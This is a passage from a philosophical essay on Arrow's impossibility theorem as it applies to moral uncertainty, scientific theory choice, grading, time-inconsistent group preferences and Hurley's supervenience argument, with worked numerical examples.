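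Gustafsson and Torpman's version includes rules for ties. Without them, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, a man with equal credence in a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, following a different favourite theory each day. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule stops him from switching to the theory he has violated more recently. If the favourite theory permits several options, the agent uses the second favourite to choose among them, and then the third if several remain, as in the lexicographic rule.

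For any fixed credences, the favourite theory is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense. Credence determines only which theory the agent follows. Loyalty would determine the agent's choices just as completely with 34% credence, against two rivals at 33% each, as with 90%.

A common objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake on the other theories. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has medicine that she can give to a person, give to a chimpanzee or divide between them. She thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Giving all the medicine to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while dividing it is slightly wrong on both. Dividing it looks like the sensible hedge, but My Favourite Theory can't recommend it because it isn't the best option on either view.

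Gustafsson and Torpman reply that the objection depends on comparing how wrong an act is on one theory with how wrong it is on another, and that such comparisons are arbitrary. Some of these comparisons do lead to strange results. MacAskill and colleagues quote Brian Hedden's calculation about a policy that would quadruple the world's population and halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, a person would have to be more than 99.9999999916% sure that only the average matters before rejecting the policy. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that the objection about stakes has no force when the theories only rank the options.

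### Splitting the favourite theory

Another objection applies even to theories that only rank options. Suppose the graduate realises that loyalty to family and loyalty to community are separate theories, which happen to rank these three options the same way, and gives each a credence of 20%. Perfectionism, still at 35%, is now the favourite, so the graduate should teach. The recommendation has changed only because the graduate has divided the theories more finely.

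Gustafsson and Torpman therefore propose counting two theories as versions of the same one only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which the two disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the case of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, on which benefits to the badly off count for more. This person isn't sure how much more, and so has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which disagree only in rare cases. Because the rule counts these versions as separate theories, My Favourite Theory requires the person to follow utilitarianism, even when all 98 versions forbid what utilitarianism recommends.

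Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this counterexample relies on one of two assumptions. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that leads to cycles. Requiring near certainty instead of a bare majority makes the cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out, as the example with eleven of twelve criteria showed. The second assumption is that all versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, there is a natural way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

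The second half of this reply is less convincing. Theories can be more or less similar, so even if 98 nearly identical versions obviously belong together, there may be no natural boundary in less extreme cases. My Favourite Theory needs a boundary in every case, because its choice can depend on where the boundary falls. Methods that add up credence don't have this problem, since two versions with 20% credence each have the same effect as one with 40%.

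### Counting ranks by credence

In 2016 William MacAskill proposed a Borda count that multiplies each theory's points by the person's credence in that theory, and *Moral Uncertainty* develops the proposal. Under this count, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the graduate should teach.

| Option | Loyalty | Perfectionism | Utilitarianism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 40 × 2 | 35 × 0 | 25 × 1 | 105 |
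| Teaching | 40 × 1 | 35 × 2 | 25 × 0 | 110 |
| Charity work | 40 × 0 | 35 × 1 | 25 × 2 | 85 |

Caring has more first-place credence than teaching but also more last-place credence, which My Favourite Theory ignores. The weakest link in the cycle is the preference for charity work over caring. Reversing it would put caring first, as My Favourite Theory does.

The method violates independence. If utilitarianism ranked caring above charity work instead of below it, caring would have 130 points and overtake teaching, even though no theory would have changed its ranking of caring and teaching.

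MacAskill and colleagues describe a hiring decision where three theories have the same cyclic pattern, with credences of 40%, 30% and 30%. Each candidate comes first once, second once and last once, so they argue that the most probable ranking should win, and the Borda count gives the same result. By that argument, caring should also win in the graduate's case, but there the Borda count selects teaching. In this pattern, the count selects the favourite theory's best option only if the theory that ranks the favourite's second choice first has less than a third of the person's credence. If perfectionism had 33% and utilitarianism 27%, caring would win by 107 to 106. The intuition about the hiring case is therefore poor evidence for the Borda count.

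### Why give up independence?

A better case for counting ranks involves a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, acquit him or call for a retrial, which would probably avoid the riot.

| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
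| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontology | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict, even though conviction is the worst option according to theories that together have 65% of her credence. A retrial ranks first or second on every theory and gets 134 points under the Borda count, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that looking only at the top option, or only at the favourite theory, ignores relevant information.

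Julia's case doesn't show that she should give up independence, however, because pairwise majority also selects the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues have a different argument against majority methods, based on a condition they call *updating consistency*, which requires that becoming more confident in a theory never make the outcome worse according to that theory. In their example, a military commander has four plans to choose from and some credence in each of five theories. Ranked Pairs, which accepts majorities from the strongest to the weakest, at first selects plan D. One of the theories ranks the plans C, D, B, A. When the commander's credence in that theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and credence in the others falls in proportion, Ranked Pairs selects B, which the theory ranks below D.

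The economist Hervé Moulin proved that any method that always selects the majority winner, meaning an option that beats every other by majority, when one exists, has this defect in some cases with four or more options. The Borda count can't have it, because extra credence in a theory adds more points to the options that theory ranks higher. In the commander's case, its choice moves from A to D.

My Favourite Theory also satisfies updating consistency, because raising the credence of one theory either leaves the favourite unchanged or makes that theory the new favourite. Updating consistency is therefore no reason to prefer the Borda count to My Favourite Theory, and the objection to My Favourite Theory still depends on cases like Julia's.

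To single out the Borda count from other point systems, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called *cancellation*. It requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. Susan's medicine is such a case, since the two views rank her options in exactly opposite orders. All three options therefore tie under the Borda count, and to justify dividing the medicine as a hedge, she would need to consider how wrong each option is.

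As with default rules, giving up independence can reward voters for misreporting their rankings. If the utilitarian ranking in the graduate's case belonged to a group of voters who wanted to stop teaching from winning, they could make caring win by pretending to rank it first. But the graduate already knows how each theory ranks the options and would only be deceiving themselves, so MacAskill and colleagues reasonably give this worry no weight.

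### Do ranks contain enough information?

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count treats theories that only rank options as if they also specified how much better one option is than another. With three options, it gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, which suggests equal differences in value, though the theory may not recognise differences of any size. Maskin defends the Borda count by treating the number of options ranked between two others as evidence of how far apart those two are in value. This doesn't answer the objection, because if a theory only ranks options, there is no such distance to estimate.

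The Borda count can be described without distances. For each option, the graduate adds up its margins of credence against the others. Teaching loses to caring by 30 percentage points and beats charity work by 50, for a total of +20. Caring beats teaching by 30 and loses to charity work by 20, for a total of +10. These numbers measure only the graduate's confidence. But the method still lets teaching's large win over charity work make up for its loss to caring, and someone who has to choose between teaching and caring may reasonably ask why charity work should affect the result.

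MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player narrowly beats everyone, while another narrowly loses to that player but beats everyone else easily. They admit that it isn't obvious which player did better.

Tarsney also objects that the result depends on how the person divides up the options. Suppose the graduate could care for their grandmother either by moving in or by visiting every day, and every theory rates the two equally. To handle ties, the graduate scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. When caring was a single option, teaching scored 20 and caring scored 10. When caring is split into two options, each scores 10 and teaching scores −10, so the graduate should now care for their grandmother.

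MacAskill and colleagues concede that this would be bizarre and respond by giving each option a size. If caring has size one third, each way of caring might have size one sixth, and teaching stays ahead. Tarsney doubts that sizes can be assigned in any natural way without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Gustafsson adds that sizes help only when one option divides into two. If an aunt also falls ill, and every theory rates caring for her the same as caring for the grandmother, the graduate has a new option with its own size. With four options of equal size, caring wins again, although the aunt's illness seems to have no bearing on whether caring is better than teaching.

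Tarsney prefers a majority-based method that voting theorists call the uncovered set. It excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats, which is close to Nishimura's test for the transitive core. Listing two ways of caring does not affect whether the method excludes teaching. According to Tarsney, the method also mostly avoids the objection about changes in credence. In the commander's case, it permits A, B and D before the change and A, C and D after it, so the plan ranked best by the theory that gained credence replaces one of those it ranks worse. The drawback is that the method excludes nothing in a cycle of three, so although Julia should call for a retrial, the graduate may choose any option.

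Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, later proposed a method that does not rank the options. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The person should do what this parliament would decide if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Delegates for a theory with 25% credence would then have a chance of winning to bargain with, which they would lack under My Favourite Theory.

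### Is dominance by one theory forced?

Weighting the theories by credence doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, which also covers rules that treat criteria unequally. But the dictator needn't be the most probable theory, because a rule that always followed the least probable one would also satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

The Borda count has no dictator, but it removes the graduate's cycle only when all three options are available. With two options, it selects the one that the theories with more total credence prefer, so a graduate who faced the options in pairs would choose caring over teaching, teaching over charity work, and charity work over caring. If the charity withdrew its offer, the graduate would switch from teaching to caring.

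The graduate could avoid this by scoring each option against every conceivable option, available or not. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject that approach, mainly because nobody could work out the scores. They accept the cycles instead, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that people with such cycles can't be exploited. Gustafsson replies that reasoning even a little way backwards from later choices is enough to rebut Ahmed's defence.

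If the graduate follows the theories whenever they all agree, ignores unavailable options, and never chooses in a cycle, whatever the theories' rankings, then one theory must dictate the graduate's choices. My Favourite Theory appeals to people who insist on both ignoring unavailable options and avoiding cycles.

Gustafsson has since given up the view, because following one theory doesn't prevent every kind of loss. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60%. If it favours the first theory, they will choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it favours the second, the bold option will instead be worth 1 on the first theory and 5 on the second. My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option in both situations. But if the first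 theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of always being bold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always being safe. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true, so the person follows a plan with a lower expected value on both theories.

The Borda count has the same problem, since it also follows the more probable theory when there are two options. The argument doesn't compare value across theories, but it requires each theory to measure value, so it doesn't apply if the theories only rank options. If they do measure value, Gustafsson suggests that the best approach may be to fix exchange rates between them, even arbitrary ones, and keep to those rates.

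My Favourite Theory is therefore something the graduate would have to choose. Its advantage is that the choice between caring and teaching would never depend on what else is available. Its disadvantage is that the other theories, which together have 60% of the graduate's credence, would have no influence except when loyalty ranks the options equally.

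## Choosing between scientific theories: using more than rankings

Moral theories were the graduate's criteria, but when a scientist compares rival accounts of the planets, the theories are the options. In a 1977 essay, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for judging theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that there is "no neutral algorithm" for choosing a theory, because two scientists who accept all five criteria can weigh them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational.

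Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that if each criterion only ranks the theories, and Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements for combining those rankings, then there is no acceptable way to combine them. Okasha finds this more worrying than Kuhn's view that there are many acceptable ways and no way to single out the right one. If Kuhn is right, scientists can look for further requirements to narrow the choice, or accept that rational people may use different methods. Neither response helps if no method meets even the minimum requirements.

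Kuhn also thought that the criteria were ambiguous. Copernicus's theory used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting the positions of the planets took just as much work, so it's unclear which theory was simpler. Okasha responds by treating economy and ease of calculation as two separate criteria. This removes the ambiguity but leaves scientists with one more criterion to weigh.

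### Do Arrow's conditions apply to science?

Okasha thinks unanimity is undeniable, since a theory that does better on every criterion must be better overall. He also finds independence compelling, because the choice between a simpler theory with greater scope and a more accurate one shouldn't depend on how a third theory ranks. But Gaertner (2018) reports in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* that the philosopher Davide Rizza would use information about which theories rank between two others, as the Borda count does.

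Okasha accepts that there would be reason to relax unrestricted domain if, for example, every gain in simplicity meant a loss of accuracy. But he doubts that such trade-offs always hold, and adds that excluding the profiles they rule out might not solve the problem anyway. A simple case supports his second point. If scope is the only other criterion, simplicity and accuracy cancel out in every majority vote, so there are no cycles, but the result always agrees with scope. Michael Morreau has a different objection to unrestricted domain. He argues that a criterion such as simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only one way.

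Arrow's theorem also assumes that each criterion ranks all the theories, but scope may not. If one theory has greater scope than another only when it implies everything the other does and more, many pairs of theories can't be compared by scope. Okasha considers this assumption a reasonable idealisation, since it's no more realistic for voters than for criteria.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two theories, and most of Kuhn's own examples are choices between two, such as oxygen against phlogiston. But scientists often have more than two options. If two variables are correlated, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Climate researchers compare many models at once.

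That leaves the condition against dictatorship. A strict empiricist might put accuracy first and use the other criteria only to break ties, which is the lexicographic rule. Okasha objects that someone would still have to decide whether simplicity or scope comes second and, more importantly, that data contain measurement errors, so the theory that fits them best isn't always the best theory. Suppose a scientist is choosing between a straight line, y = a + bx, and a curve, y = a + bx + cx². The best curve always fits at least as well as the best line, because a line is a curve with c = 0. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, random errors will almost always make some curve fit slightly better. A scientist who put accuracy first would choose that curve and could therefore make worse predictions about new data.

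The philosopher Marcel Weber proposed in 2011 that fruitfulness should be the dictator instead. Stegenga (2015), in a reply to Okasha also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, reports two of Weber's reasons: Kuhn himself saw fruitfulness as the main reason scientists adopt a new framework for research, and nothing commits science to giving all the criteria equal weight. Stegenga replies that the condition against dictatorship only rules out weights so unequal that one criterion decides every case, so fruitfulness could count for much more than accuracy without violating it. If fruitfulness were a dictator, a theory that suggested slightly more new research would win even if its predictions were far worse.

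### Scores need a common scale

Okasha prefers a solution from Amartya Sen, who in 1970 extended Arrow's framework by replacing rankings with numbers. For example, the job seeker could score each offer out of 10 on each criterion and add up the scores.

| Offer | Pay | Interest | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |

The three criteria rank the offers as before, and pairwise majority would still produce a cycle, but B now has the highest total. But the job seeker could just as well have scored pay out of 20. The pay scores would then double to 18, 12 and 6, and A would win with 28 points to B's 26 and C's 20. The new scores contain the same information about pay as the old ones. In both cases, A is as far ahead of B as B is ahead of C.

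Sen proved that scores like these don't avoid Arrow's result if each criterion has its own arbitrary scale. A scale is arbitrary if we can multiply all its scores by a positive number, or add the same number to all of them, without changing what they represent, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A method for combining the criteria must then give the same ranking after any such change to any one criterion's scores.

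The proof uses independence, which for scores means that the ranking of A and B depends only on their scores. On pay, A scores 9 and B scores 6. Dividing by 3 and adding 5 turns these into 8 and 7, and other changes of scale can turn them into any pair of numbers in which A's is higher. The same goes for interest and location. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on which of them is ahead on each criterion, and Arrow's theorem already covers methods that use only that.

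A job seeker might fix the scales by always giving the best offer on each criterion 10 points and the worst 0. B's pay is halfway between A's and C's, so it gets 5 points for pay and beats A by 15 points to 13.3 overall. But if C's pay improves enough to raise its original score from 3 to 5, C is still the worst-paid offer and still gets 0, while B's score for pay falls to 2.5. A now beats B by 13.3 to 12.5, although neither A nor B has changed. This method avoids an arbitrary choice of units, but it violates independence because its scales depend on C.

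The job seeker needs a way to compare points across criteria. If a point for pay is worth as much as a point for interest or location, then anyone who doubles the pay scores must double the others too, so B stays ahead. The scales can have different zero points, because adding 5 to every offer's pay score raises all three totals equally. Adding up comparable scores respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks any two offers using only their own scores.

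Multiplying the scores means comparing the jobs by percentages. B wins with 6 × 9 × 5 = 270, against 216 for A and 144 for C, because A's 50% advantage over B in pay and 20% advantage in location don't make up for B's 125% advantage in interest. Doubling the pay scores doubles all three products, so B still wins. This method works if every criterion has a natural zero and no negative scores. Pay has a natural zero, but it's harder to say what a job with zero interest would be. The choice of zero matters because adding 5 to every interest score would make A beat B by 486 to 420.

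Stegenga divides Arrow's independence condition into three requirements to show what this escape gives up. When comparing two options, a method must ignore all other options, use only the order of the two on each criterion, and make no comparisons between criteria. Sen's approach keeps only the first requirement, while the Borda count gives up the first and keeps the other two.

### Probability and simplicity as numbers

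Okasha's main example of the escape is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying two probabilities. A theory's prior is how probable it was before the evidence came in, and its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Suppose three theories have these values.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 6% |
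| Third | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The second theory wins. If the priors were 60%, 25% and 15% instead, both criteria would rank the theories as before, but the products would be 6%, 5% and 3.75%, so the first theory would win. The method therefore uses more than rankings. It respects unanimity and compares two theories using only their own probabilities, and neither the prior nor the likelihood alone determines the ranking.

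The Bayesian method does violate unrestricted domain, because probabilities can't be above 1 and the priors of competing theories can't add up to more than 1, but Okasha proves that this isn't how it avoids Arrow's result. Any set of scores can be rescaled to fit these limits without changing their order, so the limits don't exclude any rankings. If the method could use only the order of the priors and the order of the likelihoods, Arrow's conditions would still be impossible to satisfy.

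Another of Okasha's examples, the Akaike criterion, addresses the problem of curves that fit the errors in the data. It takes the logarithm of a theory's likelihood, which measures how well the theory fits the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters, a and b, and the curve above has three. If their log-likelihoods are −20 and −19.5, the line scores −22 and the curve −22.5. The line ranks higher even though the curve fits better, because the curve's better fit adds only 0.5 to its score and its extra parameter subtracts 1.

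Both methods avoid Arrow's problem, but they may bring back Kuhn's. Someone could subtract two points for each parameter instead of one, or give the prior more influence than the likelihood, and still satisfy every condition the original methods satisfy. Okasha doesn't try to assess the arguments that Bayesians and supporters of the Akaike criterion give for their particular formulas. If those arguments fail, scientists have many acceptable methods and no way to choose between them, as Kuhn said.

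Stegenga thinks examples like these are too unusual to help much. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Fruitfulness may never give more than a ranking. It makes sense to say that Lavoisier's oxygen theory was more fruitful than Priestley's phlogiston theory, but not that the gap between them was larger than the gap between Aristotle's and the medieval philosopher Nicole Oresme's theories of motion. If accuracy can be measured numerically but fruitfulness can only be ranked, one way to combine them without arbitrary choices is to reduce accuracy to a ranking too, which discards the extra information in the numbers.

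Even the numbers for accuracy depend on convention. Statisticians usually add up the squares of a theory's errors, but Stegenga points out that they could use fourth powers instead. This choice can change which theory counts as more accurate. Suppose theory A misses two measurements by 2 units each, while theory B gets one exactly right and misses the other by 2.5. The squared errors add up to 8 for A and 6.25 for B, so B counts as more accurate. With fourth powers, the totals are 32 for A and about 39 for B, so A does.

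Stegenga also asks what role Kuhn's five criteria play in the Bayesian example. If they help determine the probabilities, scientists need a method for turning them into probabilities, and that method faces Arrow's problem. If the probabilities replace them, Okasha has dropped the criteria that raised the problem. A Bayesian could reply that people can judge a theory's probability without calculating it from separate rankings. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how much simplicity or scope should affect the judgment, which Kuhn thought no rule could settle.

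Okasha and Stegenga disagree less than this suggests. Stegenga accepts that ignoring comparable numbers where they exist would be irrational, and Okasha accepts that scientists may have only rankings in the large disputes that interested Kuhn. On either view, someone fitting a curve to data has a way out of Arrow's theorem that the biologists of the 1940s may have lacked.

### Grades

People who can't put a number on a theory's simplicity may still be able to call it good or poor. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2016) use such verdicts in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*. In their method, scientists give each theory a verdict on each criterion, a scoring function turns the verdicts into numbers, and these numbers produce a complete and transitive ranking. Gaertner and Wüthrich show that the method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions restated for numbers.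 Unlike the points in a Borda count, the score for a verdict of "good" doesn't depend on how many other theories did better or worse.

An agent can also use grades without turning them into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that ranks options by their median grade, the middle one when the grades are put in order. The job seeker might grade the three offers like this.

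| Offer | Pay | Interest | Location | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
| B | good | excellent | poor | good |
| C | poor | acceptable | excellent | acceptable |

B comes first, and A and C tie for second. With three criteria, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It never produces a cycle, because the grades have a fixed order. It respects unanimity, because an option with a higher grade on every criterion has a higher median. No single criterion determines the ranking, and the order of A and B depends only on their own grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow accepted that his theorem didn't cover voters who give grades.

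In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026), scientists likewise grade every theory on every criterion, using one common scale without numbers. The grades show whether a theory that comes first on a criterion satisfies it very well or only slightly, which a ranking can't express.

All these methods depend on what the grades mean. If "good" is a higher standard on one criterion than on another, the median combines grades that aren't comparable. Suppose the job seeker becomes more generous about location and stricter about pay. A's location rises to good and B's to acceptable, while A's pay falls to good and B's to acceptable. Each criterion still ranks the offers as before, but A's median is now good and B's is acceptable, so A comes first.

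Morreau proved in 2016 that if the thresholds for awarding grades can vary freely from one grader to another, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. A job seeker who grades all three criteria personally has an advantage over a group of voters, who may each have a different idea of what counts as good. But the job seeker still has to decide what level of pay is as good as a given level of interest. Grades make that comparison easier to express, because they need only a few broad levels instead of an exact exchange rate, but they don't supply it for someone who has no view about it.

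### When criteria discount the future differently

Comparable numbers may not be enough when a decision has effects over time. A criterion with a discount factor of 0.8 multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.8 for each period of delay. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple who benefit equally from anything they share but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They choose by adding their utilities together, so the utilities are already comparable. The same model can represent two motives within one person.

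| Choice | Value of 10 units at the earlier time | Value of 15 units one period later |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier time is now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 |
| Earlier time is one period away | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 |

The couple would take 10 units now rather than wait for 15. But if both options are delayed by one period, they plan to wait for the 15. When the time comes, they face the first choice again and abandon the plan if they still give their utilities equal weight. Each partner alone would be consistent. The impatient one would always take the 10 units, since 15 × 0.5 is only 7.5, and the patient one would always wait, since 15 × 0.8 is 12.

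Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem also arises when utilities aren't simply added up. They assume that each member has a constant discount factor and a smooth utility function that increases with consumption, and that all members receive the same stream of benefits over time. The combined preference must also be represented by a smooth utility function, respect unanimity, and be time consistent. They call a preference time consistent if postponing two streams equally never changes how they rank, and periods in which the streams are identical never affect the comparison. Under these conditions, the combined discount factor must equal one member's. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member's preferences alone determine the combined preference.

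A compromise rate is consistent over time, but it violates unanimity. In an extreme version of the example, one member cares only about the present, the other counts all periods equally, and the pair use a discount factor of 0.5. They compare receiving 10 units in each of three periods with receiving 11, then 4, then 16. The first member prefers the uneven stream because 11 is more than 10, and the second prefers it because its total is 31 rather than 30. But at the compromise rate, the even stream is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 and the uneven one is worth 11 + 2 + 4 = 17, so the pair would reject the stream that both prefer. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an example for any compromise rate. The examples need at least three periods, because an average rate works when there are only two.

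The member who prevails is not necessarily a dictator in Arrow's sense, because Jackson and Yariv allow a different member to prevail when the preferences change. For example, a couple could always follow whichever partner is more patient. But in any given case, the less patient partner's discount rate would have no effect.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements: that the group carries out its plans, and that it ranks future options the same way at every date, regardless of the past. If the group gives up the second requirement, it can satisfy the first without letting one member decide. To do so, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. If the couple start with weights of 1 each, their weights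 after one period are 0.5 and 0.8. The 10 units are then worth 13 and the 15 units 13.35, the same as when the couple made the plan, so the couple still choose to wait.

Millner and Heal argue that taking account of the past is often fair. In their example, twin sisters inherit equal shares of a fortune, and one spends hers much faster. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past would divide the remaining money equally again, taking from the sister who had saved. They find it more plausible to ignore the past when decisions pass from one group of people to another, as between generations.

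Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a related conclusion about artificial agents with several objectives. Engineers usually train such agents with rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. In Pitis's example, an agent can work or play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent evaluates each plan by adding its values for the two objectives.

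| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards at every step, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no method of combining the objectives avoids this in general if it meets the following conditions. The objectives and the combined preference must all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's. The agent must be indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is. The method must work for any objectives, whatever their discount factors, and every objective must be able to affect the combined preference. These conditions conflict because when two plans are equally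 good for play, the agent's preference between them depends only on work, so it has to discount the future at work's rate. When two plans are equally good for work, it has to discount at play's rate, and a single rate can't match both.

Letting the weights depend on the past, as Millner and Heal propose, solves the problem. After the first step, the weights for play and work become 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective.

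This agent is consistent, and both objectives influence its original plan. But the weight on work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, so after ten steps it is more than 350 times as large. Play affects the early decisions but has almost no effect on later ones. Pitis is also concerned that the agent's first preferences would bind it forever, even if its objectives later changed, and suggests letting the inherited weights gradually fade. In one example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional break. With permanent weights, it would play once and then work forever, whereas with slowly fading weights it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the agent's original preferences, this plan is worth about 3% less than the best one.

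## Moral values that cannot change their rankings

Grades, weights and exchange rates avoid Arrow's theorem by giving an agent more information than rankings alone. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985), and again in a 1989 book, that the theorem doesn't apply to someone weighing moral values in the first place.

Suppose a teacher who cares about both kindness and justice finds that a struggling student has copied part of an essay. The teacher can let the student rewrite it, lower the mark, or send the case to a formal hearing.

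| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Rewrite | Lower mark | Hearing |
| Justice | Lower mark | Hearing | Rewrite |

Justice puts the rewrite last because the student would escape any penalty, and the hearing second because the penalty would probably be too harsh.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that work for every profile, including one in which kindness ranks the hearing first. This requirement makes sense for voters. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, imagines an elderly British voter, Bob, who ranks Labour first, the Liberal Democrats second and the Conservatives third. Bob could have moved to the right in middle age and reversed this ranking, so an electoral rule should be able to handle either ranking. But according to Hurley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral value cannot "change its mind" about a given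 set of options.

The reason is supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. How kind the hearing would be depends on facts about it, such as how long it lasts, who attends and how much it frightens the student. Once those facts are fixed, so is its kindness. The same goes for the rewrite and the lower mark, so the ranking of the three by kindness is fixed too. A hearing that was kinder than a rewrite would have to differ from this one in some other way, perhaps by being short and private, which would make it a different option. A profile with a different kindness ranking of these same three options is therefore impossible.

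This removes unrestricted domain. The teacher has only one possible profile, and a rule isn't defective because it gives no answer for impossible ones. Independence also becomes trivial, because it compares two profiles of the same options and the teacher has only one. The proof for pay and interest would stop at its first use of independence, where it moves to a different profile.

Hurley's argument relies on describing the options fully. If "hearing" means whatever the school's panel decides to do, it could fall anywhere in a ranking by kindness, depending on facts the teacher doesn't yet know. Arrow justified unrestricted domain by appealing to this kind of ignorance. A teacher who is unsure what kindness requires may have to prepare for several profiles even though only one is really possible.

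### Fixed rankings in science

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, makes a parallel argument about scientific theories, using a small model he calls Toy Science. In this model, a theory is the set of possible worlds it allows, and it is as complex as the simplest of them. If a world with souls as well as matter is more complex than a world with matter alone, then a theory that requires souls is more complex than one that doesn't. A theory's fit depends on the shortest distance between a world it allows and a world the data allow.

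Simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only one way, because a theory's complexity depends only on which worlds it allows. The ranking by fit can vary with the data. In one of Morreau's examples, 13 bodies of data produce all 13 possible rankings of three theories. But when one theory implies another, the implied theory fits at least as well whatever the data are, just as the best curve fits at least as well as the best straight line.

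These restrictions exclude almost all the profiles that unrestricted domain requires. With seven theories and two criteria, unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle 2,236,627,849 profiles, but the possible bodies of data in Morreau's example produce at most 511.

Okasha, who had argued that Arrow's theorem threatens rational choice between theories, accepts this criticism but has some doubts about which features of a theory are essential to it. Newton's theory of gravity would have been the same theory in a different notation, but presumably not with an inverse cube law, and it's hard to say where the boundary lies. The philosopher David Hull held that a theory is a lineage of ideas united by descent. On that view a theory could have been very different, perhaps different enough to change which of two theories is simpler. Hurley's argument avoids this difficulty if any change in the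 facts about an option produces a different option.

Okasha's more important reply is that rejecting unrestricted domain isn't enough to avoid the impossibility, because Arrow's other conditions also can't be satisfied together on many smaller sets of profiles.

### One policy for many cases

A teacher who will deal with dozens of plagiarism cases may want a policy. The facts of each case fix both rankings, but the rankings can differ between cases. For example, a hearing may be the kindest response if a student disputes the accusation and wants to clear their name. If the teacher treats "rewrite", "lower mark" and "hearing" as labels for whatever those responses would involve in each case, the policy may have to handle every profile after all, and Arrow's theorem would then apply to the labels.

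Morreau and Okasha both think this reading of the theorem is likely to cause confusion, partly because it makes independence more demanding. Applied to labels, independence requires the same verdict in any two cases where kindness favours a rewrite and justice favours a lower mark, even if one student copied a sentence and the other copied the whole essay. A teacher could reasonably reject this requirement.

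Morreau prefers to state this kind of demand explicitly, as a separate condition called neutrality. If every criterion ranks one pair of options the same way as another pair, neutrality requires the overall ranking to order both pairs the same way, whichever options they contain.

### Neutrality in a single case

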